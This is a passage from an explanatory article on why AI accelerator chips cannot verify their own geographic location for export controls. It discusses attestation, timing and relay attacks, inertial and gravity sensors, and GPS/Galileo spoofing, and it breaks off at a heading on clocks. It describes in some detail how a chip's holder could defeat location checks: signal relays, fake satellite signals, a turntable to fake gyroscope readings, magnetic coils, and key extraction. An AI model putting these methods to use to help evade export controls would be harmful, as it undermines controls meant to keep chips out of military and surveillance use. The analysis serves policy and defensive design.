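# Why an AI chip cannot establish its own geographic location

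## What a country rule asks a chip to know

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100 or B200, is a chip designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Large data centres use thousands of them. The United States restricts exports of powerful accelerators to China and several other countries, partly to keep them out of military and surveillance work, but smugglers get around the restrictions by routing chips through third countries. Officials usually can't track a chip once it has left its exporter. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) listed this as an unsolved technical problem, since nobody had a way to know where an exported chip was or who owned it.

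Several proposals would have the chip help enforce country rules. Some would have it help an authority find out where it is, which is also the aim of the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress. Others would have it stop or slow down in the wrong country without anyone giving the order. Both approaches are limited because whoever physically has a chip (its holder) controls its power, cables and surroundings, so the chip cannot establish its own location without trusted information from outside.

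Suppose a server with eight accelerators is licensed for export to a data centre in Singapore. Its holder switches it off, crates it and ships it about 2,600 km to Shenzhen, China, where a technician plugs it in again. Singapore is a realistic example, since *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names it, along with Thailand and Malaysia, as a place with a high risk of diversion. The licence is in effect a location rule, meaning one that depends on where the chips are. The server now breaks that rule, but what, if anything, has changed inside it?

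### What a chip can prove about itself

A modern AI chip can establish a good deal without outside help. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how recent Nvidia chips check their firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and governs its operation, at startup and run it only if it carries Nvidia's digital signature. (A digital signature is a number that only the owner of a secret key can produce, but that anyone can check.) The chip can enforce this rule itself because it already holds everything it needs to do the arithmetic. But the result is the same in Singapore and in Shenzhen, so the firmware check is a poor model for a country rule.

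The chip can prove its identity to others as well. Nvidia fuses a unique secret number, the device key, into each chip at manufacture. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of these chips, describes how the chip combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign a report. A verifier (the regulator, maker or auditor who wants assurance) follows a chain of five certificates from the chip back to Nvidia and then checks the signature. The signed report, called an attestation, establishes which chip is responding and what firmware it runs. It contains nothing about location, so the eight accelerators in Shenzhen will produce attestations as genuine as the ones they produced in Singapore.

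Attestation also depends on the key staying secret. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a holder who can read the key out of one chip can load it into another, leave that second chip in the permitted place, and have it answer as if it were the first. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, think laboratory tools such as focused ion beams might be able to extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. On 24 Nvidia H200s, their method picked the right chip 98.8% of the time, and every time when they took the better of two runs. They have not yet shown that a chip's fingerprint stays the same after transport or a change of temperature, which is an important gap for verifying location.

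### Who applies the rule

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish two arrangements that discussions of "location verification" often conflate. Either an outside authority determines where the chip is and then decides what to do, or the chip determines its own location and restricts itself. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, uses the term "region locking" for disabling a chip whose location cannot be confirmed, and compares it to printer cartridges that work only in printers from the same region.

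The comparison makes the task look easier than it is. A cartridge only checks that its region code matches the printer's. Neither device determines what region it is in, so the two will still print if they are moved together to another continent.

The two arrangements also differ in how they handle a chip that does not reply. A verifier who gets no reply to a query can send an inspector. The cause may be innocent, since, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, a chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot answer, and diversion in transit goes undetected for the same reason. Under a self-enforced rule nobody investigates, so the firmware needs a fixed response to missing evidence, and every option has a serious drawback. If the chip keeps working, the holder can evade the rule by blocking the signal. If it stops, a data centre with a broken network link loses the use of its machines. A grace period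 is a compromise, but the chip must then measure how long ago it last confirmed its location, and IAPS notes that this could require a reliable clock on the chip.

### Why the place has to arrive as an input

A chip's behaviour is a function f(S, X) of its internal state S and its external inputs X. S includes its firmware, stored data, keys and manufacturing quirks. X is everything that reaches the chip from outside, such as electrical power, clock signals, data on the cables, heat, vibration and radio waves. Location can affect the chip's behaviour only by changing X, so a chip with the same S and X would behave the same way in Shenzhen as in Singapore.

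Now suppose the holder makes X in Shenzhen the same as it would have been in Singapore. S has not changed on the journey, so f(S, X) is the same and the chip behaves as if it had never left. This holds for any f, so better firmware does not help. An extra sensor does not help either, because its reading is part of X and the holder controls the surroundings it measures.

In practice, the holder has less to do than this suggests, because only the inputs that the firmware uses need to match. However, the argument covers only whether imitation is possible, and the difficulty varies from easy for some inputs to very hard for others. To support a country rule, a chip therefore needs an input that carries information about its location and that the holder cannot fake. Feeding a device false signals so that it produces a false result is called spoofing, and the holder has roughly three ways to do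 it.

A trusted server in Singapore could send nearby chips a message meaning "you are in Singapore". A digital signature prevents a chip's holder from forging the message, since the holder lacks the server's secret key. The holder could still record a genuine message and replay it next month in Shenzhen. The chip can prevent that by sending the server a fresh random number each time and accepting only a reply that includes it. Tee and Happel need the same precaution when a server queries a chip. If the query never changed, a holder could store one correct answer, move the chip, and keep resending that answer.

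The holder's remaining trick is to use a relay. A small computer left in Singapore passes the chip's random number to the trusted server and sends the server's reply on to the chip in Shenzhen. The signature is valid and the random number matches. Cryptographic checks on the message cannot reveal the relay, because it alters nothing.

The relay takes time, though, which helps the verifier. Signals cover about 300 km per millisecond in air or vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a signal between Singapore and Shenzhen takes at least 9 milliseconds each way, or about 13 through a perfectly straight fibre. The higher speed is a physical limit, but a holder with a good radio or laser link could in principle beat the fibre time. A short relay adds little delay. IAPS gives the example of Kaliningrad, which is Russian territory about 100 km from the Polish city of Gdansk,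 or half a millisecond by fibre.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a dishonest host can inflate a round-trip time (the time between sending a message and getting the reply) but cannot push it below the signal's true travel time. A quick reply therefore proves that whatever replied is close, while a slow reply proves very little.

It also matters whose clock times the replies. A verifier uses its own equipment, which the holder cannot reach. A chip that applies the rule to itself must do its own timing. If it takes its clock signal from the circuit board around it, the holder controls that input too and can slow the clock to make a distant server look near.

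Cryptographers have proved a related limit. *Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) studies whether a party can use its position as its only credential. In the standard technique, verifiers at several known points send random numbers and time the replies. The paper proves that no such protocol is secure against several cheats working together, none of whom is at the claimed position. The cheats spread out, copy and share whatever they receive, and between them give each verifier the right answer at the right time. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) studies protocols that use quantum messages, which nobody can copy, and shows that cheats who share enough entanglement beforehand can break any of these too.

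The theorem applies when position is the only credential, and the chip proposals depend on that limit. Buhrman and colleagues mention a different model, due to Adrian Kent, in which the party also shares a secret key with the verifiers. An accelerator with a device key is in a similar situation. An accomplice in Singapore can receive the verifier's question promptly but cannot sign the answer, and has to pass the question to the chip in Shenzhen and wait. If the holder extracts the key, the accomplice can sign on the spot, and the impossibility result applies again.

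### Easier questions than "where"

A country rule does not always require an answer to the hardest question, which is where the chip is. IAPS separately lists the tasks of confirming that a chip is in a stated place, confirming that it is not in a forbidden one, and detecting that it has probably moved since installation. For the Singapore server, a very rough location would be enough if it ruled out China.

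A chip can test whether it has moved by comparing current readings with ones it recorded earlier, without knowing where either set was taken. A holder trying to pass the chip off as "somewhere in Singapore" might succeed with any plausible set of signals, but to hide a move, the holder must match one particular record. The test shows that the chip is in the right country only if someone trustworthy established where it started.

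The other is whether some known object is still near the chip. The object can have its own secret key and answer fresh questions, and at short range a timing test can leave almost no time for a relay, because a signal crosses three metres in about ten billionths of a second. Reuel and colleagues describe related ideas, such as having chips confirm one another's identities, or setting a computing task that only a large number of machines in one place could finish in time. The weakness is that the known object can be moved along with the chip. If the eight accelerators check only for each other, they will pass in Shenzhen, because the holder shipped them all in the same crate.

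Answering either question therefore takes outside information only at the start, when somebody has to confirm where the chip or the object is fixed. Whether that is enough depends on how hard it is to move them without the devices detecting it.

### Three kinds of holder

Chip holders differ greatly in how much they will spend on attacks and how much they fear discovery, and a method that works on one may be useless against another. The usual classification comes from a 2024 report by the Washington think tank CNAS, and Brass and Aarne apply it to location. A minimally adversarial holder, such as an American technology company in their example, spends little on attacks and badly wants to avoid discovery. A covertly adversarial holder, such as an international shell company, will spend a lot but still wants to avoid discovery. An openly adversarial holder, such as a rogue state or its intelligence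 service, spends heavily and does not care who finds out.

In the running example, a Singapore cloud company with American customers would probably never move the server. If it did, even an easily spoofed location report might expose the move, because nobody there would have bothered to spoof it. For holders like this, IAPS accepts insecure but accurate methods, including satellite positioning. A shell company would set up the relay described above. A state laboratory might cut open one of the eight accelerators and try to read its key.

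If a state does not mind exposure, a verifier who knows that a server is in Shenzhen can achieve little directly, because no inspector can go and retrieve it. Only a rule that the chip enforces itself would still deprive the state of anything, but a state is also the holder best able to defeat such a rule. CNAS warns that commercial chip security does not typically aim to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues explain that this is because a major purpose of such security has been to protect the user's secrets from other people, whereas a location rule makes the user the possible attacker.

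IAPS still sees some value here, because the holder has to build and run the spoofing equipment and will sometimes make mistakes. That is fair, but the effort depends on the attack. Reading out device keys takes delicate work on every chip, while a single working false signal can serve thousands of chips.

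## What sensors inside a sealed server could measure

The Earth's rotation would be very hard for a chip's holder to fake, because the holder cannot change how fast the ground turns. A sealed server with good instruments could therefore measure something true about its location without an antenna or network link. This is the strongest objection to the claim that a chip needs outside information to locate itself, and it is partly right.

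Studies of chip location mostly ignore sensors sealed inside a server. IAPS sorts the available methods into three families, all of which use outside signals, and the tracking options in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) are timed pings, nearby radio emitters and satellite positioning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also relies on timed replies. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys says that almost all ways for a device to find its location involve radio or network technology. The physics of sealed sensors comes from studies in navigation and geophysics that don't apply it to AI chips, so its consequences for a server are inferences.

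### Latitude from the Earth's rotation

A gyroscope measures how fast it is rotating relative to the distant stars. A server bolted to the floor still turns with the Earth, once every 23 hours and 56 minutes, or 15.04 degrees per hour. At the North Pole the floor turns like a turntable at that full rate. At the equator it does not turn about the vertical at all, because the whole rotation is about a horizontal axis pointing north. In between, the rate about the vertical is

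15.04° per hour × sin(latitude).

Accelerometers sense the pull of gravity, which gives the vertical direction, so the server need not be level. *A New Self-Alignment Method without Solving Wahba Problem for SINS* (2024) describes a procedure for estimating a vehicle's latitude and orientation together from such sensors.

The rate is about 0.35 degrees per hour in Singapore, at about 1.35° N, and about 5.8 in Shenzhen, at about 22.5° N. The difference also matters for the country rule. Apart from small islands in the South China Sea, China's southernmost territory is the tip of Hainan, at about 18° N, where the rate is about 4.7 degrees per hour. A trustworthy reading of 0.35 would rule out China but would not identify Singapore. Malaysia and most of Thailand, the other places that Avellar and Grunewald single out for diversion, also lie south of Hainan.

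A gyroscope's drift, the false rotation it registers when nothing is turning, limits how accurately it can measure latitude. *Inertial sensors technologies for navigation applications* (El-Sheimy and Youssef, 2020) gives typical drifts and prices for each grade of gyroscope. The latitude errors below are those drifts divided by 15.04 × cos(22.5°), the rate at which the vertical component of Earth's rotation changes with latitude near Shenzhen.

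| Grade | Gyroscope drift | Resulting latitude error | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic (submarines) | 0.0001–0.001° per hour | under 0.5 km | $1 million |
| Navigation (airliners) | under 0.01° per hour | under 5 km | $100,000 |
| Tactical (short-range weapons) | 1–10° per hour | 460 km or more | $2,000–$50,000 |
| Commercial (cars, phones) | 0.1° per second | no usable reading | $10 |

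The better tactical units could separate Singapore from Shenzhen. The $10 part could not, since its drift is 360 degrees per hour, about 24 times the rotation it would have to detect. *Stochastic High Fidelity Autonomous Fixed Wing Aircraft Flight Simulator* (2023) similarly notes that low-quality gyroscopes cannot find north from the Earth's rotation because their bias masks the signal. *Diffusion denoiser-aided gyrocompassing* (Ben-Arie, Engelsman and colleagues, 2025) notes that some cheap gyroscopes now approach the necessary sensitivity, though vibration and temperature still disturb them. Both are a problem in a server full of fans.

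The holder could fake the reading from a single gyroscope. A turntable in Shenzhen that turned the server against the Earth's rotation at 5.4 degrees per hour, one revolution in under three days, would produce Singapore's figure. Readings from three gyroscopes at right angles are much harder to fake, because together they give the server's total rotation, which is 15.04 degrees per hour for an object at rest anywhere on Earth. On the turntable, the total would drop to 13.9. To make up the difference, the holder would also have to rotate the server about a horizontal axis, and the accelerometers would soon detect the tilt.

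So a good enough set of sensors could measure the server's latitude, and a holder who leaves the case intact would struggle to falsify it. This exception is narrow, because even a perfect gyroscope would only place the server somewhere on a line around the globe. Kolkata, at about 22.6° N, is at almost the same latitude as Shenzhen. The vertical component of the Earth's rotation rate differs between the two city centres by about 0.007 degrees per hour, which is less than the drift allowed in a navigation-grade gyroscope. A licence for a data centre in Kolkata, or in Kaohsiung in Taiwan, could not rely on this measurement.

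### Gravity and altitude

Gravity also changes with latitude, because the Earth bulges at the equator and its surface moves fastest there. By the standard formula, gravity at sea level is about 750 milligals (each about a millionth of normal gravity) stronger in Shenzhen than in Singapore. But it weakens by about 0.3 milligals for every metre of height, and a single reading can't separate the effect of latitude from that of height. A site about 3,000 m up in the mountains of China's Yunnan province has roughly the gravity of Singapore at sea level. A gravity reading that matched Singapore's would therefore, on its own, rule out Shenzhen but not all of China.

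Ordinary accelerometers are poor at this. In a sea trial described in *GNSS-free quantum gravity-aided navigation and fine-scale marine surveying* (Everitt, White and colleagues, 2026), the classical sensors alone were off by 570 milligals, most of the difference between the two cities. Dedicated gravimeters do far better, but a traditional one weighs nearly 20 pounds and costs $100,000, according to Hackaday's *Small and Inexpensive MEMS Gravimeter* (2016). Everitt and colleagues report that high-performing classical instruments used at sea take up 33 to 134 litres, and that US military programmes are aiming for quantum ones of 10 to 20 litres.

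*Integration of a high-fidelity model of quantum sensors with a map-matching filter* (2025) describes gravity as immune to jamming and spoofing. This is fair for a submarine whose enemy is far away, but the holder of a server can physically manipulate the sensor. If it measures gravity along only one axis, tilting the server by a little over two degrees lowers the reading in Shenzhen to Singapore's value. With three sensors at right angles, tilting no longer works, and the holder would have to raise the server by about 2.4 km to get the same reading.

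### Longitude

Neither measurement described so far can reliably distinguish Shenzhen from Kolkata, and better instruments would not fix this, because the Earth's spin is the same everywhere along a line of latitude. Ben-Arie and colleagues' equations for the rotation that a stationary gyroscope senses along each of its three axes include latitude and the direction the device is facing, but not longitude.

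Navigators traditionally found longitude by comparing local solar time with the time at a reference place such as Greenwich. The Earth turns about 15 degrees per hour, so if the Sun is at its highest when a clock set to Greenwich time reads 6 a.m., the navigator is about 90 degrees east. A sealed server can contain the clock this method needs, but it has no view of the Sun or anything else outside the Earth.

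A gravimeter inside a sealed server could detect the pull of the Sun and Moon, which passes through walls and changes gravity by up to about 0.3 milligals over a day. The device that Hackaday describes, a tiny weight on a spring built at the University of Glasgow, was stable enough to record these tides for six days. The Moon passes over Shenzhen about an hour and three-quarters before it passes over Kolkata, and the timing of the tides shifts with it. A server with such a gravimeter, a correct clock and an astronomical table could in principle work out its rough longitude in a few days.

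Measuring tidal changes in gravity may be the best way for a sealed server to establish its location, though nobody seems to have tried it for this purpose. The method needs a clock that was set correctly, has not drifted too far, and cannot be changed by whoever holds the server. The tidal signal is also easy to forge because it is tiny. Slowly raising and lowering a server in Shenzhen by less than a metre twice a day would make its tidal readings match Kolkata's.

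### Dead reckoning from a known start

A server could keep track of where it has been by dead reckoning. Accelerometers measure each change of speed, a computer adds the changes up to get velocity and then distance, and gyroscopes track direction. El-Sheimy and Youssef emphasise that the result is relative to the initial position, so someone trustworthy has to enter that position for the Singapore server.

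Errors accumulate as the system adds up its measurements. If a small gyroscope error tilts its estimate of "down" by a tenth of a degree, it counts part of gravity as sideways acceleration, and after a minute its position is off by about 30 m. Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, found an average error of over 150 m after 60 seconds for a system built from small, cheap sensors. In *RoNIN* (2019), simply adding up phone sensor readings gave a typical error of 675 m. A neural network cut that to under 4 m, but it had learned how people move while carrying phones, which doesn't help locate a server in a crate.

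Expensive sensors are a different matter. Nagamori, Hatano and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-structure Raman interferometry with metastable barium for magnetically resilient inertial sensing*, work through the errors of a stationary system. A constant accelerometer error makes the position swing back and forth every 84 minutes without growing, while a constant gyroscope error pushes it steadily east or west, by roughly

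Earth's radius × gyroscope error × time.

A gyroscope error of 0.01 degrees per hour produces a position error of about 1.1 km after an hour and 800 km after a month. *Development of compact cold-atom sensors for inertial navigation* (2016) includes a table calculated the same way, in which consumer gyroscopes have a position error of more than 11,000 km after one hour, over a quarter of the way round the world.

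The grades are only a rough guide. Zotov complains in *Do We Need Another Standard?* that the industry uses the labels inconsistently, and gives the limit for navigation grade as one nautical mile (1.85 km) of drift in the first hour. The unit in Everitt and colleagues' sea trial, which its manufacturer called navigation-grade, drifted 26 km in six hours. Nagamori and colleagues say the best systems are approaching one nautical mile a month. At that rate, a server's position estimate would be off by only about 110 km after five years, which is accurate enough to tell Singapore from China. But at El-Sheimy and Youssef's price of about $1 million, the instrument would probably cost more than the server's eight accelerators.

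A server in a rack hardly ever moves, so the firmware could reduce drift by holding the position fixed while the sensors are quiet and updating it only when they detect movement. On a four-hour flight, a navigation-grade unit that met Zotov's limit would drift by perhaps 7 km.

Dead reckoning needs an unbroken record of motion, but the holder in the running example began by switching the server off. The instruments would therefore need their own battery. If they drew 15 watts, a two-week sea voyage would take about 5 kilowatt-hours, or some 25 kg of lithium cells, and the holder could leave the crate in a warehouse until the cells ran down. When power returned, the unit would have its old position and no way to tell whether that was still right. The firmware could treat every gap in the record as a possible move and refuse to work, but the sensors would then serve only to detect a possible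 move, and someone outside would have to confirm the new position.

### Magnetic and gravity maps

Ships and aircraft correct drift in their estimated position by comparing measurements with a map. The Earth's magnetic field is 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla strong, and rocks in the crust add variations of 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometres, which are stable for years. *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 6,700 km of flights over Australia with a system that navigates by these variations. On the best flight, the final position estimate was off by 22 m. The sensor head takes up 144 cubic centimetres and the smallest complete set 4.2 litres, so the set would fit in a large server. The paper also reports that the strategic-grade inertial unit was of similar size.

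Lemonwala and Niure Kandel (2026), in *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation*, tested a method for weaker, drone-sized sensors on recorded flights near Ottawa, though they simulated the quantum sensor. In one run, the position error fell from kilometres to about 32 m. Everitt and colleagues used gravity readings to estimate a ship's position off north-eastern Australia without satellite positioning. Over 83 km, the readings cut the final error from 26 km to about 4 km.

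These results don't transfer well to a server rack. All three systems began with a rough position. Muradoğlu and colleagues' system tolerates an initial error of up to 4 km, while Lemonwala and Niure Kandel's started with an uncertainty of 300 m, or 1,500 m in their "lost" case, where a few runs never recovered. All three also relied on movement. A vehicle collects a long sequence of readings, and only a few paths on the map fit that sequence. A stationary server gets only one value, which many other places share.

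The maps are outside information, although a server could store them before shipment. Their quality varies. Everitt and colleagues used a satellite map of the sea in which errors caused by nearby land can extend 17 km offshore, and more than half of the detail is in features wider than about 16 km.

A holder can also easily change magnetic readings. Muradoğlu and colleagues call magnetic navigation largely unspoofable, which is true for an aircraft at 19,000 feet. Even there, interference from the vehicle can be 100 to 1,000 times larger than the variations on the magnetic map, and a server carrying hundreds of amperes also produces interference. The field does roughly distinguish our two cities, since it points upwards out of the ground in Singapore and downwards into it in Shenzhen, and a phone's magnetometer, which costs around a dollar, could detect the difference. But two coils a metre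 in radius, each with ten turns of wire carrying about four amperes, could reverse the vertical part of the field around the server.

### Mains frequency

The cheapest clue to location is the frequency of the server's mains electricity, which is 50 Hz in China and Singapore and 60 Hz in Taiwan and South Korea. Japan uses both, with 50 Hz in Tokyo and 60 Hz in Osaka. A circuit costing a few dollars could tell the two frequencies apart, and a 60 Hz reading would count against mainland China. This would separate Kaohsiung from Shenzhen, which latitude can't do, but it couldn't separate Singapore or Kolkata from mainland China, because India and Singapore also use 50 Hz.

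The frequency also varies slightly as demand rises and falls, in a pattern particular to each grid. Chowdhury and Sarkar (2019), in *Location Forensics Analysis Using ENF Sequences Extracted from Power and Audio Recordings*, trained a classifier to recognise the grid behind a recording from these fluctuations, without a record of the grid from the same moment. *InterGridNet* (2025) applies neural networks to audio recordings for a similar purpose. A server might therefore tell two 50 Hz grids apart using only stored examples. Locating the server within a grid is harder. According to *Feasibility Study on Intra-Grid Location Estimation Using Power ENF Signals* (2021), most earlier work assumed that the signal is the same everywhere on a connected grid at a given time.

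Forensic analysts benefit because whoever made a recording usually wasn't thinking about the mains hum, but the holder of a server can anticipate the check and alter the hum. Many data centres already run on backup supplies that convert mains power to direct current and then generate fresh alternating current. Such equipment can produce 50 Hz, 60 Hz, or a replay of fluctuations recorded earlier on Singapore's grid.

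### From the sensor to the chip

Of all these readings, latitude from three good gyroscopes is the hardest to falsify from outside the case, so the holder may prefer to attack the connection between the gyroscopes and the accelerators. IAPS, discussing satellite receivers that resist spoofing, thinks extra hardware such as gyroscopes is unlikely to fit on a cutting-edge AI chip. If so, the sensors would sit elsewhere in the server and send their readings to the accelerators over a wire. A holder who opens the case can cut the wire and supply false readings. If the sensor unit signs its readings with its own key, the holder can leave the unit running in Singapore and relay its genuine, signed readings to the accelerators in Shenzhen.

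Preventing this requires a case that the holder cannot open without disabling the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one proposed device, the FlexHEG, which combines a tamper-detecting enclosure with a secure processor that can shut the accelerator down. The paper's rough estimate is two to five years of work, assuming strong political will, though most of its estimates are low-confidence. A latitude sensor would be most trustworthy inside such an enclosure, but the paper points out that a strong enough FlexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, because a regulator could remotely control what the chips do wherever they are.

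## A chip with a satellite receiver

Sealed sensors could give a server its latitude, but finding its longitude would take a precise gravimeter and several days of readings. A satellite receiver finds both within a minute or so. The part costs a few dollars and is in every phone. IAPS puts its accuracy at between 3 and 100 metres, far finer than is needed to tell which country a chip is in. A manufacturer could fit a receiver beside the accelerators and program the firmware to disable them when the receiver reports a position outside Singapore.

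### Position from four satellites

The US Global Positioning System (GPS) has 32 satellites about 20,200 km up, according to the U.S. Space Force (2026), and the European Union's Galileo system works the same way. Each satellite carries atomic clocks and continually broadcasts the time and a description of its orbit. A receiver subtracts the time of sending from the time of arrival and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. The shortest trip takes about 67 milliseconds, and a timing error of a millionth of a second changes the calculated distance by 300 m.

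The clock in a cheap receiver is wrong by far more than that. However, the error affects every satellite's measurement equally, so the receiver can treat it as one more unknown. For a satellite at the known position xⱼ, the measured distance is

ρⱼ = |x − xⱼ| + c·b

where x is the receiver's position, b is the amount by which its clock runs ahead, and c is the speed of light. The position has three coordinates and the clock error makes a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites to solve for them all.

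These equations do not depend on how the signals travelled, so the receiver computes a position from whatever signals reach its antenna. GPS and Galileo satellites broadcast to receivers, which never reply. The formats of the civilian signals are public, so anyone can build a receiver, or a transmitter that produces signals in the same format.

Genuine signals can mislead it too. Suppose an antenna at position a picks up the real satellites, and the signals then take an extra time δ to reach the receiver. Every measured distance becomes

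ρⱼ = |a − xⱼ| + c·(b + δ)

The receiver now solves for x = a and a clock error of b + δ. It reports the antenna's position, a, instead of its own, and the extra delay, δ, changes only the clock error.

### The cable from the roof

An operator could use a cable from an antenna on the roof to bring satellite signals to chips inside a data centre. This could answer the common objection that the signals don't reach indoors. IAPS, for example, thinks chips in data centres are unlikely to receive them consistently, given the metal and radio interference around them. Many data centres already have such a cable because their machines need to agree about the time. *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization* (Narula and Humphreys, 2017) gives the example of Google's Spanner, a database that needs closely matched clocks in different data centres to keep its records consistent. The operator could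 run a branch of the existing cable to each rack of accelerators.

A rooftop antenna would fix reception, but it would not make the reported position more trustworthy. A hundred metres of coaxial cable delays the signal by roughly half a microsecond, so a receiver in the basement reports the position of the roof, with its clock off by that amount. This is good enough for an honest operator. By the second equation, however, the length of the link does not affect the reported position. If the roof is in Singapore and the server is in Shenzhen, the receiver reports Singapore.

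Wires normally make a timing system safer because outsiders can't easily get at them, but Narula and Humphreys point out that this advantage disappears when the adversary controls the wire. They consider a hijacked clock in the middle of a wired network more dangerous than an attacker with a radio, because the clock can block the genuine signal completely. The holder of a server is already in that position because they own the antenna, the cable and everything between them.

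### Unprotected signals in practice

In 2013, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course, and the ship's instruments showed nothing wrong. IAPS also cites a 2018 study in which Zeng and colleagues misled road navigation systems with an attack that cost about $200 to develop and carry out.

False satellite signals are now common outside the laboratory. According to Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA* (2025), a growing number of users, including in civil aviation, experience position errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, often without realising it. An error of that size could easily make a server appear to be in the wrong country. The worst areas include the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East.

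In all these cases, the people using the receiver wanted an accurate position, whereas the holder of a smuggled server wants a false one. The holder can also work on the receiver in private for as long as necessary, with no crew who might notice the error. The published experiments therefore probably overstate how hard it would be to deceive a chip's receiver. IAPS concludes that a holder could make a region-locked chip with GPS accept a permitted location, and that regulators would have no way of knowing.

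Many defences against spoofing assume that the receiver's owner will cooperate. Hansen and Skalski (2026), in *DOT Liaisons to the GPS Enterprise*, a briefing from the US Department of Transportation, welcome a rule change that makes it easier for civilians to buy adaptive antennas. These antennas can favour signals from some directions and suppress others, so a ship could use one to reject a transmitter on the horizon. At a data centre, the chip's holder would install the antenna, so this defence would depend on the holder's cooperation.

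Jamming drowns out the satellite signals without imitating them. Tucker (2026), in *Mystery GPS outages traced to Russian satellite*, reports that occasional ten-second bursts of radio energy had disrupted antennas from Romania to Greenland. If chips enforced a rule on themselves by stopping work whenever they lost the satellites, anyone with a strong enough jammer could shut down a data centre, which is one more reason for a grace period.

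### Signed signals

Since 24 July 2025, Galileo has offered a partial remedy, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which lets a receiver check that the time and orbit data it receives come from Galileo. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the only service of its kind in operation.

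OSNMA relies on keys that Galileo publishes late. A satellite sends its data in blocks of 30 seconds. In the next block, it sends a short tag, which Galileo has computed from the data with a secret key. In the block after that, the satellite publishes the key, and the receiver recomputes the tag to see whether it matches. To check the key itself, the receiver uses the rule

Kᵢ = Hash(Kᵢ₊₁)

where Hash is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Hashing a newly published key again and again leads back through all the earlier keys to a root key, which Galileo has signed. Nobody can run the chain in the other direction to find the next key.

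Once a key is public, anyone can compute a valid tag for false data. The receiver therefore has to reject data that arrives after its key was due to be published, which requires its own clock, typically correct to within 30 seconds. Wang and colleagues warn that a receiver's clock may drift far while it is offline. In their tests, all four receivers that supported OSNMA accepted false positions once the attacker also controlled their clocks.

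Even with a correct clock, OSNMA would not expose a relay from Singapore to Shenzhen. Light travels the 2,600 km in 8.7 milliseconds, and the 30-second tolerance is more than 3,000 times longer. OSNMA also authenticates only the data in the signal, not the arrival times from which the receiver calculates its position. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) describes the service as a way to identify data that has not passed the check, and says that it neither prevents spoofing nor protects against jamming. The European Commission (2025) makes the broader claim that receivers can verify that a signal comes from Galileo and not from a spoofer. That claim is reasonable for forged data but not for relayed signals, which do come from Galileo.

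Strong jamming can also overcome and degrade the OSNMA check, according to a Finnish study that RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) summarises.

The nearest existing parallel to a location rule for chips may be the tachograph, a device that records how long a lorry driver has been at the wheel, because its operator has physical control of it and sometimes a motive to cheat. Since December 2025, every newly registered lorry and bus in the EU must have one that supports OSNMA. An EU-supported project to build OSNMA into tachographs combined it with other anti-spoofing techniques, which suggests that its engineers did not think the signature was enough on its own either. Tachographs are also easier to inspect than servers in a private building, because police can stop a lorry at the roadside.

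*Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (European GNSS Service Centre, 2025) describes another Galileo service, which will authenticate the arrival times of Galileo's signals. Galileo encrypts the code that receivers use for timing on one of its signals, so that a forger can't predict it. Receivers download files containing short stretches of this code, encrypted again with OSNMA keys that Galileo has not yet published. When Galileo publishes a key, the receiver decrypts the matching stretch and works out when that stretch arrived in the signal. The receiver needs no permanent secret, but it needs an internet connection to download the files.

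*Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (ESA, 2026) describes the first time receivers found their position with the service in real-world conditions. For two hours on 16 September 2026, five Galileo satellites broadcast the encrypted signal over Europe. Receivers computed their positions from it at the European Space Agency's laboratory in the Netherlands and on the Norwegian island of Andøya, where Norwegian authorities were running an annual test of jamming and spoofing. The EU plans to validate the service in 2027 before declaring it operational.

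GPS does not yet offer civilians signal authentication. In April 2026, Hansen and Skalski described the transportation department's task as developing requirements and a strategy. They outlined two options, one that would authenticate both data and timing within the satellite signals, and another that would authenticate only the data, through a separate channel.

Chimera is a candidate technique for authenticating GPS signals. A satellite changes small parts of its public timing code at places that a short-lived key determines. The satellite operator later publishes the key, and the receiver uses it to check its stored copy of the signal for the changes. *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Fast Channel Chimera Marker Key Package* (Cole and Shah, 2026), a working draft of an internet standard, distinguishes a slow version, which broadcasts the necessary data every few minutes, from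 a fast one, which sends keys over a network every few seconds. NTS-3, an experimental satellite launched in August 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Space Force launches satellite to explore new GPS technology*), carries Chimera as one of its experiments.

These services would make it much harder to fabricate a signal, but they don't stop a relay. Narula and Humphreys point out that a delayed copy passes the same cryptographic checks as the original. According to IAPS, encrypted military signals may also be vulnerable to replay, depending on how they work. A signature identifies the sender, but the receiver still has to determine whether the signal came directly and on time.

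### Clocks that could notice a late signal

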